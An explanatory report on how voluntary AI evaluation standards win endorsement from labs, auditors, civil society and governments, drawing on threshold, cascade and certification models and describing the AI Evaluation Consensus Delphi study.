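# How AI evaluation standards win endorsement from labs, auditors, industry, academics and civil society

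## What it means to endorse an AI evaluation standard

An AI evaluation is a test or investigation of an AI system, or of the organisation that builds or runs it. Some evaluations are simple, such as putting a fixed list of questions to a language model and counting the right answers. Others need specialists, secrecy and a lot of improvisation. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, by Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, explains that to find out whether a model would help a novice in biology engineer a dangerous pathogen, evaluators may have to collect questions from experts, consult classified data, try many ways of prompting the model and attempt to get around its safeguards. Each step involves choices, so two competent teams can test the same model for the same danger and reach different results.

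An evaluation standard is a shared written statement of how to carry out such tests, how to report the results, or what conditions evaluators should work under. In the pathogen example, a standard for methods might fix who writes the questions and how many attempts the model gets. A reporting standard would leave the test to the evaluators but require them to disclose who they are, what access they had and what the company stopped them from publishing. A standard for working conditions concerns the relationship between evaluator and company. For example, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an AI Evaluator Forum open letter signed by more than 100 people, asks that evaluators keep full editorial control, take no payment that depends on their findings, and get the same access as a company's own highly privileged employees.

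Engineers often use "standard" more narrowly, for a document that a recognised body has approved by consensus. Standards bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) draft and vote on these documents under fixed rules. Much of what people in AI call a standard would not meet this definition.

### Why voluntary standards need endorsers

The convener of a standard, the person or body that organises the writing and seeks support, can rarely make anyone use it. *A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development* (Lane, 2026), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), notes that the private sector leads most American work on AI standards and that the results are voluntary unless a regulator makes them compulsory. Lane also notes that a standard has no value in itself. Its benefits come from adoption, which means organisations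 using it in their own evaluations, reports or contracts.

When many standards cover the same ground and nobody knows which will win, all of them risk having no effect, as Abdu and Jacobs (2026) observe in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*, an essay in the Yale Journal of Law & Technology. They describe AI evaluation as roughly in that state, with new tests appearing constantly and little agreement among experts about which test suits which purpose. An endorsement is a public statement of support for a standard, and it gives potential users one reason to pick that standard over its rivals.

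California and dozens of countries want to make AI audits mandatory, CalMatters reported in *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). But auditors need standards to audit against, and in *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) found few substantive ones in existing regulation, which generally requires companies to have some safety policy but leaves most of its content to them. Brundage and colleagues expect "soft pressure" from customers, investors, insurers and the AI companies themselves to serve as a stopgap until legislators set such standards.

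### Degrees of support

"Support" covers everything from answering a survey to obeying a law. The table runs from the weakest commitment to the strongest.

| Degree of support | What the supporter does | What it commits the supporter to |
|---|---|---|
| Consultation | Answers a survey, attends a workshop or comments on a draft | Nothing; the person may dislike the result |
| Co-authorship | Writes, researches or reviews part of the text | At least their own contribution; how much more depends on the author note |
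| Personal-capacity signature | Signs as an individual | Agreement with the text; the employer stays free |
| Organisational endorsement | Puts the organisation's name to the text | Public approval, without any change of conduct |
| Promise to follow | States that it will apply the standard | Future conduct, usually with reputation as the only penalty |
| Demonstrated adoption | Publishes work that outsiders can compare with the standard | Conduct so far; nothing about next time |
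| Requirement | Signs a contract or falls under a law that imposes the standard | Compliance, on pain of a penalty, whatever it thinks of the standard |

Organisations need not take these steps in order. An evaluator can use a standard that it never endorsed, and a company can comply with a legal requirement while lobbying to repeal it. Taking part in a consultation does not imply agreement either. A Delphi study, for example, is a repeated survey in which participants see a summary of earlier answers and may revise their own. An expert who answers every round has only been consulted, even if the convener later prints the expert's name.

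Co-authorship is especially easy to mistake for endorsement. *Frontier AI Auditing* has 48 named authors, with affiliations including Stanford, the product-testing company UL Solutions, and METR and Apollo Research, two organisations that test AI models for dangerous capabilities or behaviour. A note on the first page says that each author contributed significant writing, research or review to at least one section, but that, except for the corresponding author, Miles Brundage, authorship "does not entail endorsement of all claims in the paper". Nor does it imply endorsement by anyone's organisation. A reader who sees METR beside three of the names can therefore conclude that three people at METR worked on the paper, but not that METR supports its recommendations. The disclaimer is reasonable, because the paper ranges from insurance to cryptography and few people could vouch for all of it.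 It probably made it easier to recruit a wide range of contributors, but it also made each name a weaker sign of support.

Brundage and several co-authors, including Charles Foster of METR and Conrad Stosz of the evaluation organisation Transluce, later signed the September letter about working conditions. Signing takes a minute and co-authoring can take weeks, but a signature conveys more agreement because it covers the whole of a short text. All the signatories signed in a personal capacity, with affiliations "for identification only", so they committed only themselves. A reader might sensibly guess that Transluce is sympathetic because its chief executive signed, but nobody could hold the organisation to the letter.

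Promising to follow a standard is a stronger form of endorsement, provided the text is specific enough to show when the promise has been broken. On 29 September 2026, six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (The Free Press Journal, 2026) described the accord as "morally binding", with room for federal legislation later. *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) pointed out that the companies agreed to independent assessment, but the accord does not define who may carry it out, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour.

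Adopting a standard leaves evidence that others can inspect. Desai mentions a joint offering from the American accountants' institute and an AI insurance start-up, which combines a familiar audit of a firm's controls with a certificate for AI agents and repeats the technical tests every quarter. The strongest form of adoption is a requirement, and Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments write auditing into their purchasing rules, especially for health and defence. Such a requirement binds only companies that want government contracts.

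### What each group stands to gain or lose

Evaluation standards appeal to AI companies largely for commercial reasons. Brundage and colleagues argue that a rigorous audit can reassure corporate and government customers, set a company apart in procurement, catch faults before they become incidents and supply evidence in court. But audits also cost money, can expose confidential information and may produce unwelcome findings. The expense matters more if rivals avoid it. When only careful companies submit to outside testing, they pay for a reputation that careless ones can cheaply imitate by making claims of their own, so an early endorser has good reason to want the standard to bind everyone. Companies can also want this for a less admirable reason. Abdu and Jacobs note that powerful firms sometimes favour complicated standards because these raise the cost of entry for competitors.

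Third-party evaluators, the organisations that test systems they did not build, can use a standard to secure terms that are hard to win from one client at a time. They also have a financial interest in what it requires. Desai, who wants minimum qualifications for assessors, runs a firm that sells accredited AI assurance and would presumably meet them. This interest explains part of the enthusiasm for the proposal but does not make it wrong. Evaluators are at risk because they depend on the companies they examine. Thurnherr and colleagues note that an organisation that needs repeat business has an incentive to produce favourable assessments, and one that insists on strict terms may lose the work. Evaluators could also be sued. Auditors have far less capital than AI developers, and Brundage and colleagues fear that they will turn down the riskiest systems, where outside testing would be most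 useful. A standard would make a lapse easier to prove, but it could also reduce auditors' legal risk if the law protected those who follow established best practice, as Brundage and colleagues want.

Investors, insurers and businesses that buy AI systems could rely on a shared assessment instead of each running their own investigation. But they could rely on it too heavily. Desai warns that a customer may mistake a favourable report with a narrow scope for approval of the whole system.

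Academics who endorse a standard gain influence over how the field measures AI systems, and perhaps paid audit work, but they risk their scientific reputation. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) says it remains "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want them to measure, so a researcher who endorses a method vouches for it before the science has settled.

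By endorsing a standard, civil society groups gain a say in which harms it covers. They also take a risk. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil society group, warns in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) that a badly designed assessment system could neglect the harms that affect people most, or "do more to protect AI companies than people". A group that had endorsed such a system early would share the blame.

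Governments that endorse a standard get expertise they would otherwise have to hire. Thurnherr and colleagues think that governments developing their own evaluations would have strong independence and access to classified information, but that this would be expensive and do little to help outside evaluators grow. The political risk of endorsing a voluntary standard is that people will use the endorsement to argue against passing a law.

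Nearly all of these gains are predictions, many of them from people who want more auditing. Brundage and colleagues do cite one observed benefit: government institutes in Britain and the United States found safety problems in models before release, and the developers then addressed them. This is evidence for outside testing, but it does not show whether endorsing a standard for such testing changes anything.

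### Showing results to possible endorsers

People seldom support a text they have not seen, so a convener has to decide what to show, to whom and when. The convener may have survey answers, results from a trial evaluation, or just a draft.

In a private preview, a few chosen readers see the material first and can correct errors, and a company can discuss confidential details that it would never put in a public comment. But everyone else trusts the result less, because they cannot tell whether the early readers fixed mistakes or softened conclusions. Brundage and colleagues address the same problem in audit reports by proposing that companies get a structured chance to correct factual errors, with safeguards against undue influence on the conclusions. The company's board, relevant executives and in some cases regulators would receive the full report. Other staff and government bodies would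 receive a lightly redacted version, and the public would receive a summary that the auditor attests is fair. Disputes over redaction would go to arbitration. A convener could use most of this process for a draft standard.

Publishing a draft for public comment lets people respond whom the convener did not think to invite. It also slows the process and gives the convener somewhat less control, since critics can attack wording that the drafters already mean to change. Organisations that can spare staff to write comments have an advantage, so the responses may still be unbalanced.

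The most transparent option is to publish the underlying data with a log of changes. Outsiders can then redo the analysis and see which objections changed the text, but the convener gives up confidentiality. Survey participants may be identifiable from their answers, companies may refuse to contribute, and developers can train a model on published test questions, which spoils the test. Full openness may be too dangerous for subjects such as pathogens. A convener can still publish the log and withhold the sensitive data, but readers must then take part of the reasoning on trust.

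### Where legitimacy comes from

A voluntary standard depends on legitimacy, the belief among the people it affects that it deserves their compliance. The usual way to divide legitimacy into types comes from the study of the European Union. Fritz Scharpf's *Governing in Europe* (1999) distinguished input legitimacy, which comes from the participation of the governed, from output legitimacy, which comes from solving their problems. Vivien Schmidt later added throughput legitimacy, which comes from the quality of the process in between, including its openness and accountability. For an evaluation standard, input legitimacy depends on who took part, throughput legitimacy on how the convener handled drafts and objections, and output legitimacy on whether the resulting tests work.

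*NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) presents the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate science, as a model. Governments and organisations nominate experts, and a bureau selects authors for expertise and for balance of region, gender and discipline. The authors work towards agreement through discussion instead of votes. Outside reviewers comment over several rounds, and the reports record dissent. Bommasani calls a process legitimate if it draws on experts and lets others join easily, and its result credible if it also rests on evidence and is free from outside coercion. The process takes time, and the panel has produced six assessments in 37 years.

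Abdu and Jacobs recount how, around the 1980s, small consortia of private firms began to compete with the traditional standards bodies and worked faster by skipping deliberation among a wide range of stakeholders. Such a consortium gives up some of the legitimacy that comes from participation and has to hope that its results will make up for the loss.

Abdu and Jacobs argue that AI evaluations have the authority of consensus standards without having earned it. In other technical fields, people first agree on a standard and then use evaluations to check products against it. In AI, the evaluation comes first, often from the company that sells the product, and is then used in place of a standard. They call this conflation the "standards metaphor" and argue that it makes evaluations look neutral, expert and universally applicable, although their makers have skipped the deliberation that gave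 older standards those qualities. Writing tests for child safety or election misinformation also benefits companies by making them look like authorities on those subjects.

Their evidence is a close reading of company websites, government plans and testimony. They quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, telling a US Senate subcommittee that the testing of AI is far less developed than that of cars and aeroplanes, and they read the comparison as a case for more research and later regulation. This method can show how people talk, but not how many policymakers the talk has persuaded, which they do not try to measure. They propose agreeing on standards before evaluations take place, with procedures that represent the public interest, though they doubt that this alone would settle the underlying political disputes. Pace is also a problem for this proposal, as Brundage and colleagues warn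 that traditional standards take years to update while AI capabilities change within months.

A long list of eminent signatories can make a standard look like the product of consensus even when most of them saw only the final text.

### How to check uptake

Uptake is how widely and how faithfully organisations adopt a standard, and unlike legitimacy it leaves observable evidence. Lane suggests counting purchases, downloads and citations, surveying potential adopters, and comparing published material with what the standard prescribes. In a footnote, Lane adds references to the standard in regulation, the number of laboratories accredited to run a test, and the number of certified products.

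Some of these measures are much more useful than others. A download may show only curiosity, and critics cite a standard as readily as its users do. Surveys rely on organisations' reports about themselves. The only measure on Lane's list that directly tests how faithfully organisations follow the standard is a clause-by-clause comparison with their published evaluations, and it misses organisations that keep their evaluations private.

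It is harder to tell whether a standard improved anything, because the organisations that adopt it may have been different to begin with. Lane recommends comparing how much each group changed. Suppose that before a reporting standard appears, 50% of future adopters' reports disclose what access the evaluators had, and a year later 80% do. Among non-adopters, the share rises from 40% to 60%. Comparing the two groups at the end of the year gives an estimated effect of 20 percentage points, and comparing adopters with their own past gives 30. Subtracting the non-adopters' change from the adopters' change gives 10. Even that estimate is right only if both groups would have improved by the same amount without the standard, which is doubtful when the keenest organisations join first.

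Nobody has yet applied Lane's approach to any standards, including those for AI. Lane found very little earlier work on whether standards achieve their goals, most of it descriptive, and almost none on standards for emerging technologies such as AI. The evidence Lane reviews is too limited to support the same report's claim that standards developed with their future users "inevitably" increase innovation and trust.

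## Why the order in which endorsers join matters

The organisations that like a standard best tend to join first, and everyone who decides later can see their names. Those names may make joining feel safer, suggest that the standard is good, or put people off. Early endorsers may also have already changed the text. In staged endorsement, a convener seeks support from one group after another, hoping to benefit from these effects. The main models of these effects come from sociologists and economists writing about riots, fashions, committees and telecommunications patents. None of them studied AI standards, so every application to AI evaluation below is inference.

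### Safety in numbers

Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, gave each member of a crowd a threshold, the number of others who must act before the perceived benefits of acting exceed the perceived drawbacks and that person joins in. His main example was a riot, where the risk of arrest falls as more people join, but the model also covers strikes, voting and the spread of innovations. An AI company that fears being the only one to open itself to outside testing is in a similar position.

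Ten organisations might each have a different threshold for endorsing an evaluation standard, meaning the number of signatures they need to see first, with thresholds running from 0 to 9. The organisation with a threshold of 0 signs alone. Its signature satisfies the organisation with a threshold of 1, those two signatures satisfy the next, and so on until all ten have joined.

Suppose the organisation with a threshold of 1 becomes slightly more cautious and needs two signatures before it signs. The standard then ends up with a single endorser, because nobody else will sign with only one name on the list. An observer would probably conclude that the field had rejected the standard, although nine of the ten organisations are as willing to sign as before. Granovetter, who worked through the same example with 100 people, warned that it is hazardous to infer what individuals want from what a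 group does.

The convener can close this gap by privately recruiting one of the two organisations that now have a threshold of 2. Once the list has two names, the other threshold-2 organisation joins, followed by the one with a threshold of 3, and so on until all ten have joined. The convener may not need to offer the recruit a favour. If both threshold-2 organisations agree to sign on the same day, each sees two other names on the list, which meets its threshold.

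Organisations care who has signed, but this simple version counts every signature equally, which implies that the convener should recruit whoever is easiest to persuade. Granovetter allowed for such differences by letting friends count double. Suppose a person will join a riot once half of a crowd of 100 is rioting, and 48 people already are. If everyone counts equally, that person stays out. If 15 of the rioters and five of the others are friends who count double, the weighted share is 63 out of 120, or 52.5%, and the person joins. A first endorser whom many others trust could similarly lead organisations to sign when an obscure one would not.

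Small differences matter even when thresholds don't form such a neat chain. Granovetter also modelled 100 people whose thresholds follow a bell curve around an average of 25. No more than about six people riot until the standard deviation passes roughly 12.2. The number then jumps to nearly 100, because the wider spread includes enough people with low thresholds to keep the riot growing.

To exploit this, a convener would have to know the thresholds, which are hard to measure before anyone acts. Granovetter describes a test by David Dozier, who used data on family planning in 18 Korean villages to estimate women's thresholds and then predicted adoption in five others. The predictions beat standard methods only when the estimates explained more than half of the variation in thresholds, and Dozier could not have collected some of the data behind those estimates in advance. A convener who asks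 organisations how many others would have to endorse first is likely to get even rougher estimates.

The model also assumes that each potential endorser makes a yes-or-no choice and can see how many others have joined. Private promises therefore don't influence later endorsers until they become public. If several companies follow a standard without saying so, others may wait for a level of support that already exists.

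### What a signature reveals

Early endorsers can also change what others believe about the standard's quality. In *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) imagine people deciding in a fixed order whether to adopt something that is equally likely to be worthwhile or not. Each person has a private clue, which is right more often than not, and sees earlier people's choices but not their clues. If the first two adopt, the third should adopt even with an unfavourable clue, since two adoptions outweigh one clue. The fourth person therefore learns nothing from the third's choice and is in the same position, so everyone from then on copies, in what the paper calls an informational cascade.

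Cascades, in which people follow earlier choices instead of their own evidence, are often wrong. If each person's evidence is right 70% of the time, the cascade formula implies about a 25% chance that a long line of people settles on the wrong choice. If nine people with equally good evidence voted independently, the majority would be wrong about 10% of the time. A list of ten endorsers may reflect the judgement of only the first two, because the other eight may have followed them.

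Cascades are also fragile. People in a cascade know how little evidence it rests on, so a modest piece of public news can reverse it. If people could see the evidence behind earlier choices, information would keep accumulating and would eventually correct a mistake. This is a reason to ask early endorsers of an evaluation standard to publish what they checked and found. However, Bikhchandani and colleagues assume that people gain nothing from others making the same choice, whereas an organisation may reasonably endorse a mediocre standard because its customers and auditors already use it.

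People also learn little from a signature that everyone expected. Caillaud and Tirole (2007), in *Consensus Building*, study a sponsor who needs unanimous approval from a committee and chooses which members to brief. Members can approve on trust, reject the proposal, or study the evidence, which takes effort. A member who is already confident approves without studying it, so colleagues learn nothing new from that approval.

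Suppose a good outcome is worth 1 to each of two members, a bad outcome is worth −1, and studying the evidence subtracts 0.2. A member will approve unread if their chance of benefiting is at least 50%, and will study the evidence, if offered it, when that chance is between 20% and 80%. Member A's chance is 60%, member B's is 40%, and anything that benefits B also benefits A. The sponsor briefs A. If A studies the evidence and approves, B's chance rises to 67% and B approves unread, so the proposal passes with 60% probability. If A's chance had started at 85%, A would have approved unread and B would have had to study the evidence instead. The proposal would then have passed with only 40% probability, even though A was more favourable to it at the start.

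The example suggests that a convener should first seek an endorser who might have said no and who is known to have read the text carefully. It applies only loosely, because an AI evaluation standard doesn't need a committee's unanimous approval and a convener can seldom control who reads the draft. An organisation that praises every safety initiative is easy to recruit, but its endorsement persuades few people.

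### When early support repels

In Granovetter's model, an organisation that is willing to join stays willing as numbers grow, but Granovetter pointed out exceptions. A diner may avoid both empty and packed restaurants, and a cautious rioter may join when half the crowd has joined but leave at 90% for fear of reprisals. In such cases the number of participants may never settle.

In the original example of ten organisations with thresholds from 0 to 9, suppose that the one with a threshold of 5 is a civil society group that will not join once three companies have signed. If three of the first five endorsers are companies, the group refuses. The organisation with a threshold of 6 then sees only five signatures and does not join either, so the companies' early support leaves the standard with five endorsers out of a possible ten.

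In *Label Confusion*, a study of environmental labels, Harbaugh, Maxwell and Roussillon (2010) show that when consumers are unsure how strict a label is, they doubt it most if a product with a bad reputation carries it. The researchers call this the Groucho effect and find that many competing labels make the problem worse. By the same logic, a civil society group that cannot judge a technical text may take the signature of a company it distrusts as evidence that the text is weak. Caillaud and Tirole reach a related result for groups whose members have conflicting interests, where one member's approval is bad news for another. An AI company and a group that wants to restrict its products may well have such a conflict.

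The convener could recruit the civil society group before the companies, perhaps by changing the text to suit it. Whether this works depends on the group's objection. If the group dislikes texts that companies have shaped, early involvement may satisfy it, and all ten organisations can join. If it objects to appearing beside companies at all, it will leave when they arrive. The organisation with a threshold of 9 would then have too few fellow endorsers and would leave too, followed by those with thresholds of 8, 7 and 6, leaving five. Starting with companies, as the Appia Foundation did, avoids these departures but risks the refusal described earlier.

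The Program on Negotiation's *How to Avoid Intercultural Barriers*, adapted from an article by James Sebenius of Harvard Business School, gives a diplomatic example. When the United States assembled a coalition against Iraq in 1990, Israel looked like its strongest regional ally, but Israeli membership might have kept Arab states out. The United States therefore left Israel out of the formal coalition and began with other countries. Sebenius recommends "backward mapping", in which the convener starts with the party that is hardest to persuade and asks whose prior agreement would make it most likely to say yes. The convener then asks the same question about that party, and so on back to the present. This is practical advice, not a tested theory, and it depends on the convener guessing correctly who influences whom. There is also no general rule about whether to approach easy or difficult parties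 first. Muenster and Reisinger (2026) treat differences in bargaining power as a key variable in that choice.

### How tough should the first endorser be?

A tough first endorser is more persuasive but also more likely to refuse. Lerner and Tirole (2006) analyse this trade-off in *A Model of Forum Shopping*. In their model, a sponsor owns a technology or idea and wants users to adopt it. Users cannot fully judge its quality, so the sponsor seeks approval from a certifier, such as a standards body. The sponsor can choose a tougher or more lenient certifier.

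A user's benefit from adopting is a + b + c. Here a is the strength of the proposal that everybody can see, b is quality that neither the sponsor nor the users can observe, and c is the value of any concessions the sponsor makes to users, such as free patent licences. Concessions reduce the sponsor's profit. The game has three stages:

1. The sponsor chooses a certifier and a level of concessions.
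2. The certifier learns b and decides whether to endorse. It gives some weight to users and some to the sponsor's profit, and the more it favours the sponsor, the lower the quality it will accept.
3. Users see the decision. Knowing how friendly the certifier is, they work out what its endorsement implies about b, and adopt if they expect a + b + c to be at least zero.

Suppose that b is equally likely to be anywhere between −10 and 10, and that a proposal has a visible strength of −2. Without certification, users expect a loss of 2 and do not adopt the proposal. If a certifier endorses only proposals with b of at least −6, the average b among those it endorses is 2, which is just enough to offset the visible weakness. The proposal then has an 80% chance of passing. If the visible strength is −4, users need an average b of 4, so the sponsor needs a certifier that rejects everything below −2,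 and the chance of passing falls to 60%. The sponsor could instead make concessions worth 2 to users and go back to the first certifier, which restores the 80% chance. In this example, the concessions are worthwhile if they cost the sponsor less than a quarter of its profit.

In the full model, the sponsor of an attractive proposal can choose a friendly certifier and concede little, while the sponsor of a weaker one chooses a tougher certifier and concedes more. A certifier can also be too tough, because once users are willing to adopt the proposal, more toughness only increases the risk of rejection.

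For an evaluation standard, the convener acts as the sponsor, the first endorser as the certifier and later endorsers as the users. Concessions are changes that favour the later groups, such as stronger publication rights for evaluators or better protection of confidential information for companies. A little-known company that drafts rules for testing its own products has a visibly weak proposal, so it would do better to approach a critical academic or civil society group, and accept that group's demands, than to collect signatures from its business partners. A respected and disinterested convener with a well-tested method could begin with friendly organisations, because later groups already have reason to trust the proposal.

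The comparison is imperfect. Certifiers in the model learn the hidden quality, but an expert who reads a draft standard for AI testing may still not know whether the tests will work. Users in the model also know how tough the certifier is, whereas outsiders often cannot tell why a real organisation endorsed something. Finally, the sponsor in the model gets only one attempt. Chiao, Lerner and Tirole note in a later paper that a real sponsor may apply again after one body rejects it, and a convener can likewise revise the draft and return.

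### A test on standards bodies

That later paper, *The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations*, by Chiao, Lerner and Tirole (2006), tests the model on nearly 60 bodies, mostly in information technology, telecommunications and electronics. They gave each body one point for friendliness to sponsors if it was a special interest group, one if it had only corporate members, one if it decided by majority vote rather than broader agreement, and one if it was founded after 1995. They scored concessions by whether the body required sponsors to license their patents free or on reasonable terms, and whether it required them to accept binding dispute settlement.

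As the model predicts, friendlier bodies demanded fewer concessions. The correlation between the two scores was −0.53, and the relationship persisted when Chiao and colleagues controlled for the field of technology. Bodies that required royalty-free licences averaged 0.6 for friendliness, compared with 1.6 for the rest. But few bodies had the strictest rules (9% used royalty-free licensing and 9% had a way of settling disputes), so some of these comparisons are based on only a few organisations.

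The evidence that more attractive technologies go to friendlier bodies is weaker. Chiao and colleagues could not observe attractiveness, so they used the maturity of standards in each technical field as a substitute. Bodies in mature fields averaged 1.7 points for friendliness and the others 1.1, a difference just short of statistical significance at the usual 5% level. In the 2005 working paper, the regression table gives maturity a negative coefficient, but the text describes a positive relationship.

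The sample may also be missing bodies whose rules drove away sponsors or users, because Chiao and colleagues found bodies by following one list to the next and could include only those that still existed. They compared the bodies' rules but did not observe how sponsors chose between bodies or how users responded to an endorsement. The test therefore supports the idea that toughness and concessions go together, but does not show that a tough first endorser attracts more support later.

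The tendency of sponsor-friendly bodies to demand smaller concessions was also stronger where many bodies competed. Chiao and colleagues show that this tendency can reverse where sponsors have few bodies to choose from, because a friendly body may have to demand large concessions before users will believe it. AI evaluation probably has few organisations with both the expertise and the independence to be a credible first endorser, so a convener's situation may be closer to that of a sponsor with few choices.

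### The case for staging

The main argument for recruiting endorsers in stages is that it builds momentum. If ten organisations are sent a draft at once with no names on it, most have a reason to wait, and some will forget about it. A convener who first secures two or three well-chosen endorsers can make the others more willing to sign. But momentum helps a bad standard as much as a good one. Organisations that sign because others have signed add little evidence of quality, and they may withdraw quickly if the standard fails in public. Publishing the reasons for each endorsement would help, but it would also slow recruitment and give opponents something to criticise.

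Recruiting endorsers in stages also lets the convener fix faults early. An evaluator who tries a draft on a real system may discover that it requires records no company keeps, and the convener can correct the clause before 50 organisations have approved it. But this works only for faults the first group notices. Evaluators will probably spot a missing right of access, but they may overlook a harm to people they never meet. Caillaud and Tirole's model implies that enthusiasts may not read closely at all. Including a sceptic from another group would catch more faults, but it would make the start slower and less predictable.

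Negotiation is also easier with fewer people. Ten organisations form 45 pairs that could disagree, while a convener who meets them one at a time has ten conversations. Chiao and colleagues summarise a model by Joseph Farrell in which the sponsors of rival standards each hold out for their own version, and the delay depends on how much they have at stake. A small first group with modest commercial interests might agree on a text sooner.

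Negotiating with endorsers separately is difficult because the agreements affect one another. *Sequencing bilateral negotiations with externalities* examines someone who bargains with two parties in turn. In the first bargain, the negotiator and the first party give too little weight to the second party, because the negotiator will keep only part of the gains from dealing with that party later. In the second, the negotiator and the second party ignore the effect on the first party, who is no longer negotiating. A convener might similarly promise companies strict confidentiality, find that evaluators cannot work under it, and then grant the evaluators publication rights that upset the companies. A joint meeting would have been harder to run but would have exposed the conflict at once.

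### The case against staging

Once several organisations have approved a text, any substantial change may require their consent again. This tempts the convener to give later groups a finished document that they can only accept or refuse. There is some reason to be suspicious of the models here, because they mostly describe how to win approval, not how to produce a good standard. In Caillaud and Tirole's model, the sponsor would most like the committee to approve the proposal without studying it, while the members generally want more communication.

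A convener can answer much of this objection by asking early endorsers to support a provisional version, listing the clauses that are still open and setting a date for revision. Inviting everyone at once would not guarantee equal influence anyway, since well-staffed organisations would still have an advantage. But open clauses help a late group only if the convener needs its support or must answer its objections. A small charity whose refusal would go unnoticed has little bargaining power whether groups join in stages or all at once.

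Early groups can also set the agenda, which is harder to change later than wording. If companies and evaluators have spent months on how to measure cyberattack capabilities, a group concerned with discrimination may find that every heading, definition and example is about something else. Its amendments can improve the document without changing its subject. The best argument for inviting groups in stages is that somebody has to write the first draft, and a deliberate order lets the convener choose someone other than the most powerful participants. For example, civil society groups could settle the list of harms before companies discuss the cost of testing. Companies might then ignore the standard because they did not set its agenda, but the convener would have taken that risk deliberately.

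The remaining objection is that an organisation whose name the convener badly wants can hold out until the launch is near, then demand changes that it could not have won earlier. The threshold example suggests that this danger is easy to overstate. In the original chain of ten, the standard still has nine endorsers if the organisation with a threshold of 9 refuses, but only one if the organisation with a threshold of 1 refuses. An early endorser that others are waiting for therefore has the strongest bargaining position, and the convener can weaken that position by approaching several possible first endorsers.

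Endorsers who hold out until late gain bargaining power when the convener needs unanimity or cannot replace a particular endorser, such as the only regulator with authority over the systems. A convener can prevent any single company or evaluator from blocking the standard by announcing in advance that it will go ahead with a certain number of supporters from each group. This does not work for a regulator that cannot be replaced, so the convener would do better to consult the regulator before others commit.

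## The AI Evaluation Consensus study

The AI Evaluation Consensus, a project that began in early 2026, asked 121 people which practices AI evaluations should follow. They came from four groups: academics and civil society; AI companies and industry; auditors and third-party evaluators; and government AI institutes and regulators. The project questioned all four groups at once, which put off the decision about which to recruit first as endorsers. After two rounds of questions, the panel had reached consensus on 27 of 32 practices.

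David Manheim, a researcher affiliated with the Israel Institute of Technology, leads the project's methodology and discussed it in the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *Why AI Evaluations Are Broken and How to Fix Them*. The newsletter *2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) announced the project as a preregistered protocol, meaning the organisers fixed their plan before collecting answers. This makes it harder to choose a flattering definition of consensus after seeing the ratings.

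### How a Delphi study works

The project used the Delphi method, which researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, developed during the Cold War. *RAND Methodological Guidance for Conducting and Critically Appraising Delphi Panels* (Khodyakov, Grant and colleagues, 2023) describes the method as iterative, anonymous and structured, and notes that its users often want consensus. The convener draws up a list of statements, and participants rate each one privately and can usually add comments. The convener then shows everyone a summary of the answers, sometimes rewords the statements, and asks for new ratings. This continues for a fixed number of rounds or until the answers settle.

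In a meeting, a junior auditor might not dare to contradict a well-known professor, and whoever talks longest can sway the group. A Delphi participant learns when most of the panel disagrees, and perhaps why, but not who holds which view. Changing one's mind is also less embarrassing when the other panelists can't see who did so.

But agreement can rise between rounds without any persuasion. If six of ten participants support a practice and two of the four opponents skip the second round, support rises from 60% to 75%, although nobody has changed their mind. Some drop-out is normal. *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), a two-round Delphi study of European AI policy with 29 experts, lost two of its eight academics in AI governance, law and ethics between rounds. In *Current validation practice undermines surgical AI development* (2025), participation over six rounds ranged from 46%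 to 70%. The figure of 121 participants in the AI Evaluation Consensus does not by itself show how many people answered both rounds.

Participants may also drift towards the majority, as people do in the informational cascades described by Bikhchandani and colleagues. The first round of a Delphi study records what each person thought before seeing anyone else's answers, so comparing the two rounds shows how much of the agreement came later. That comparison is less useful if the convener has reworded a disputed statement until nobody objects to it, because the panel may be agreeing to something much weaker.

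Speed and Metwally (2025) add that Delphi studies demand a lot of work from the panel, oversimplify what experts mean and suppress "conditional nuance". They were introducing a rival method that uses an AI model to assist a small panel, so they had some reason to stress the old method's faults. Still, the last complaint clearly applies to AI evaluation. An expert who thinks a pilot run is essential for a new and expensive test of AI agents, but pointless for a rerun of a familiar benchmark, cannot express both opinions in a single rating.

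### Where the 32 practices came from

The project first reviewed published advice on AI evaluation to give its panel a starting point. The review appears in an appendix to *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), whose many authors include Manheim and Andrea Loehr of the AI Evaluation Consensus. The reviewers began with 748 publications and kept 52, from which they extracted 730 recommendations, warnings and other points about how to evaluate AI. They grouped these by theme, compared the result with seven existing frameworks and arrived at 11 categories. After feedback from experts, the reviewers merged the categories into five stages and refined the items within them.

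| Stage | Practices | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Design | 12 | Define what the test measures; quantify uncertainty; explain where the questions came from |
| Before the run | 8 | Define a correct answer; pilot the test; check whether the model has already seen the questions |
| The run itself | 3 | Log what happened; document failures |
| Later life of the test | 3 | Say who can access the materials; set rules for new versions |
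| Reporting | 6 | Give evidence for claims; account for resources; help others to replicate the work |

Each practice has more detailed sub-items. Under "define what the test measures", for example, evaluators should explain how performance on the test relates to real-world use.

This preparation meant that participants didn't have to invent a list, but it also largely set the agenda. Half the papers had corresponding authors who worked in the United States, and 73% of the papers addressed developers. Reporting and transparency came up in 44% of the extracted items, and monitoring after release in 5%. Only 9% had fairness or non-discrimination as an objective. Participants can raise a neglected subject in their comments, but it starts at a disadvantage against one that already has six practices listed.

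The reviewers' own networks also had some influence on the list. All 27 papers suggested by experts passed the first screening, compared with 67 of the 712 found through database searches. This is partly because experts tend to suggest relevant papers, but Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that such suggestions could favour well-known work over marginal perspectives.

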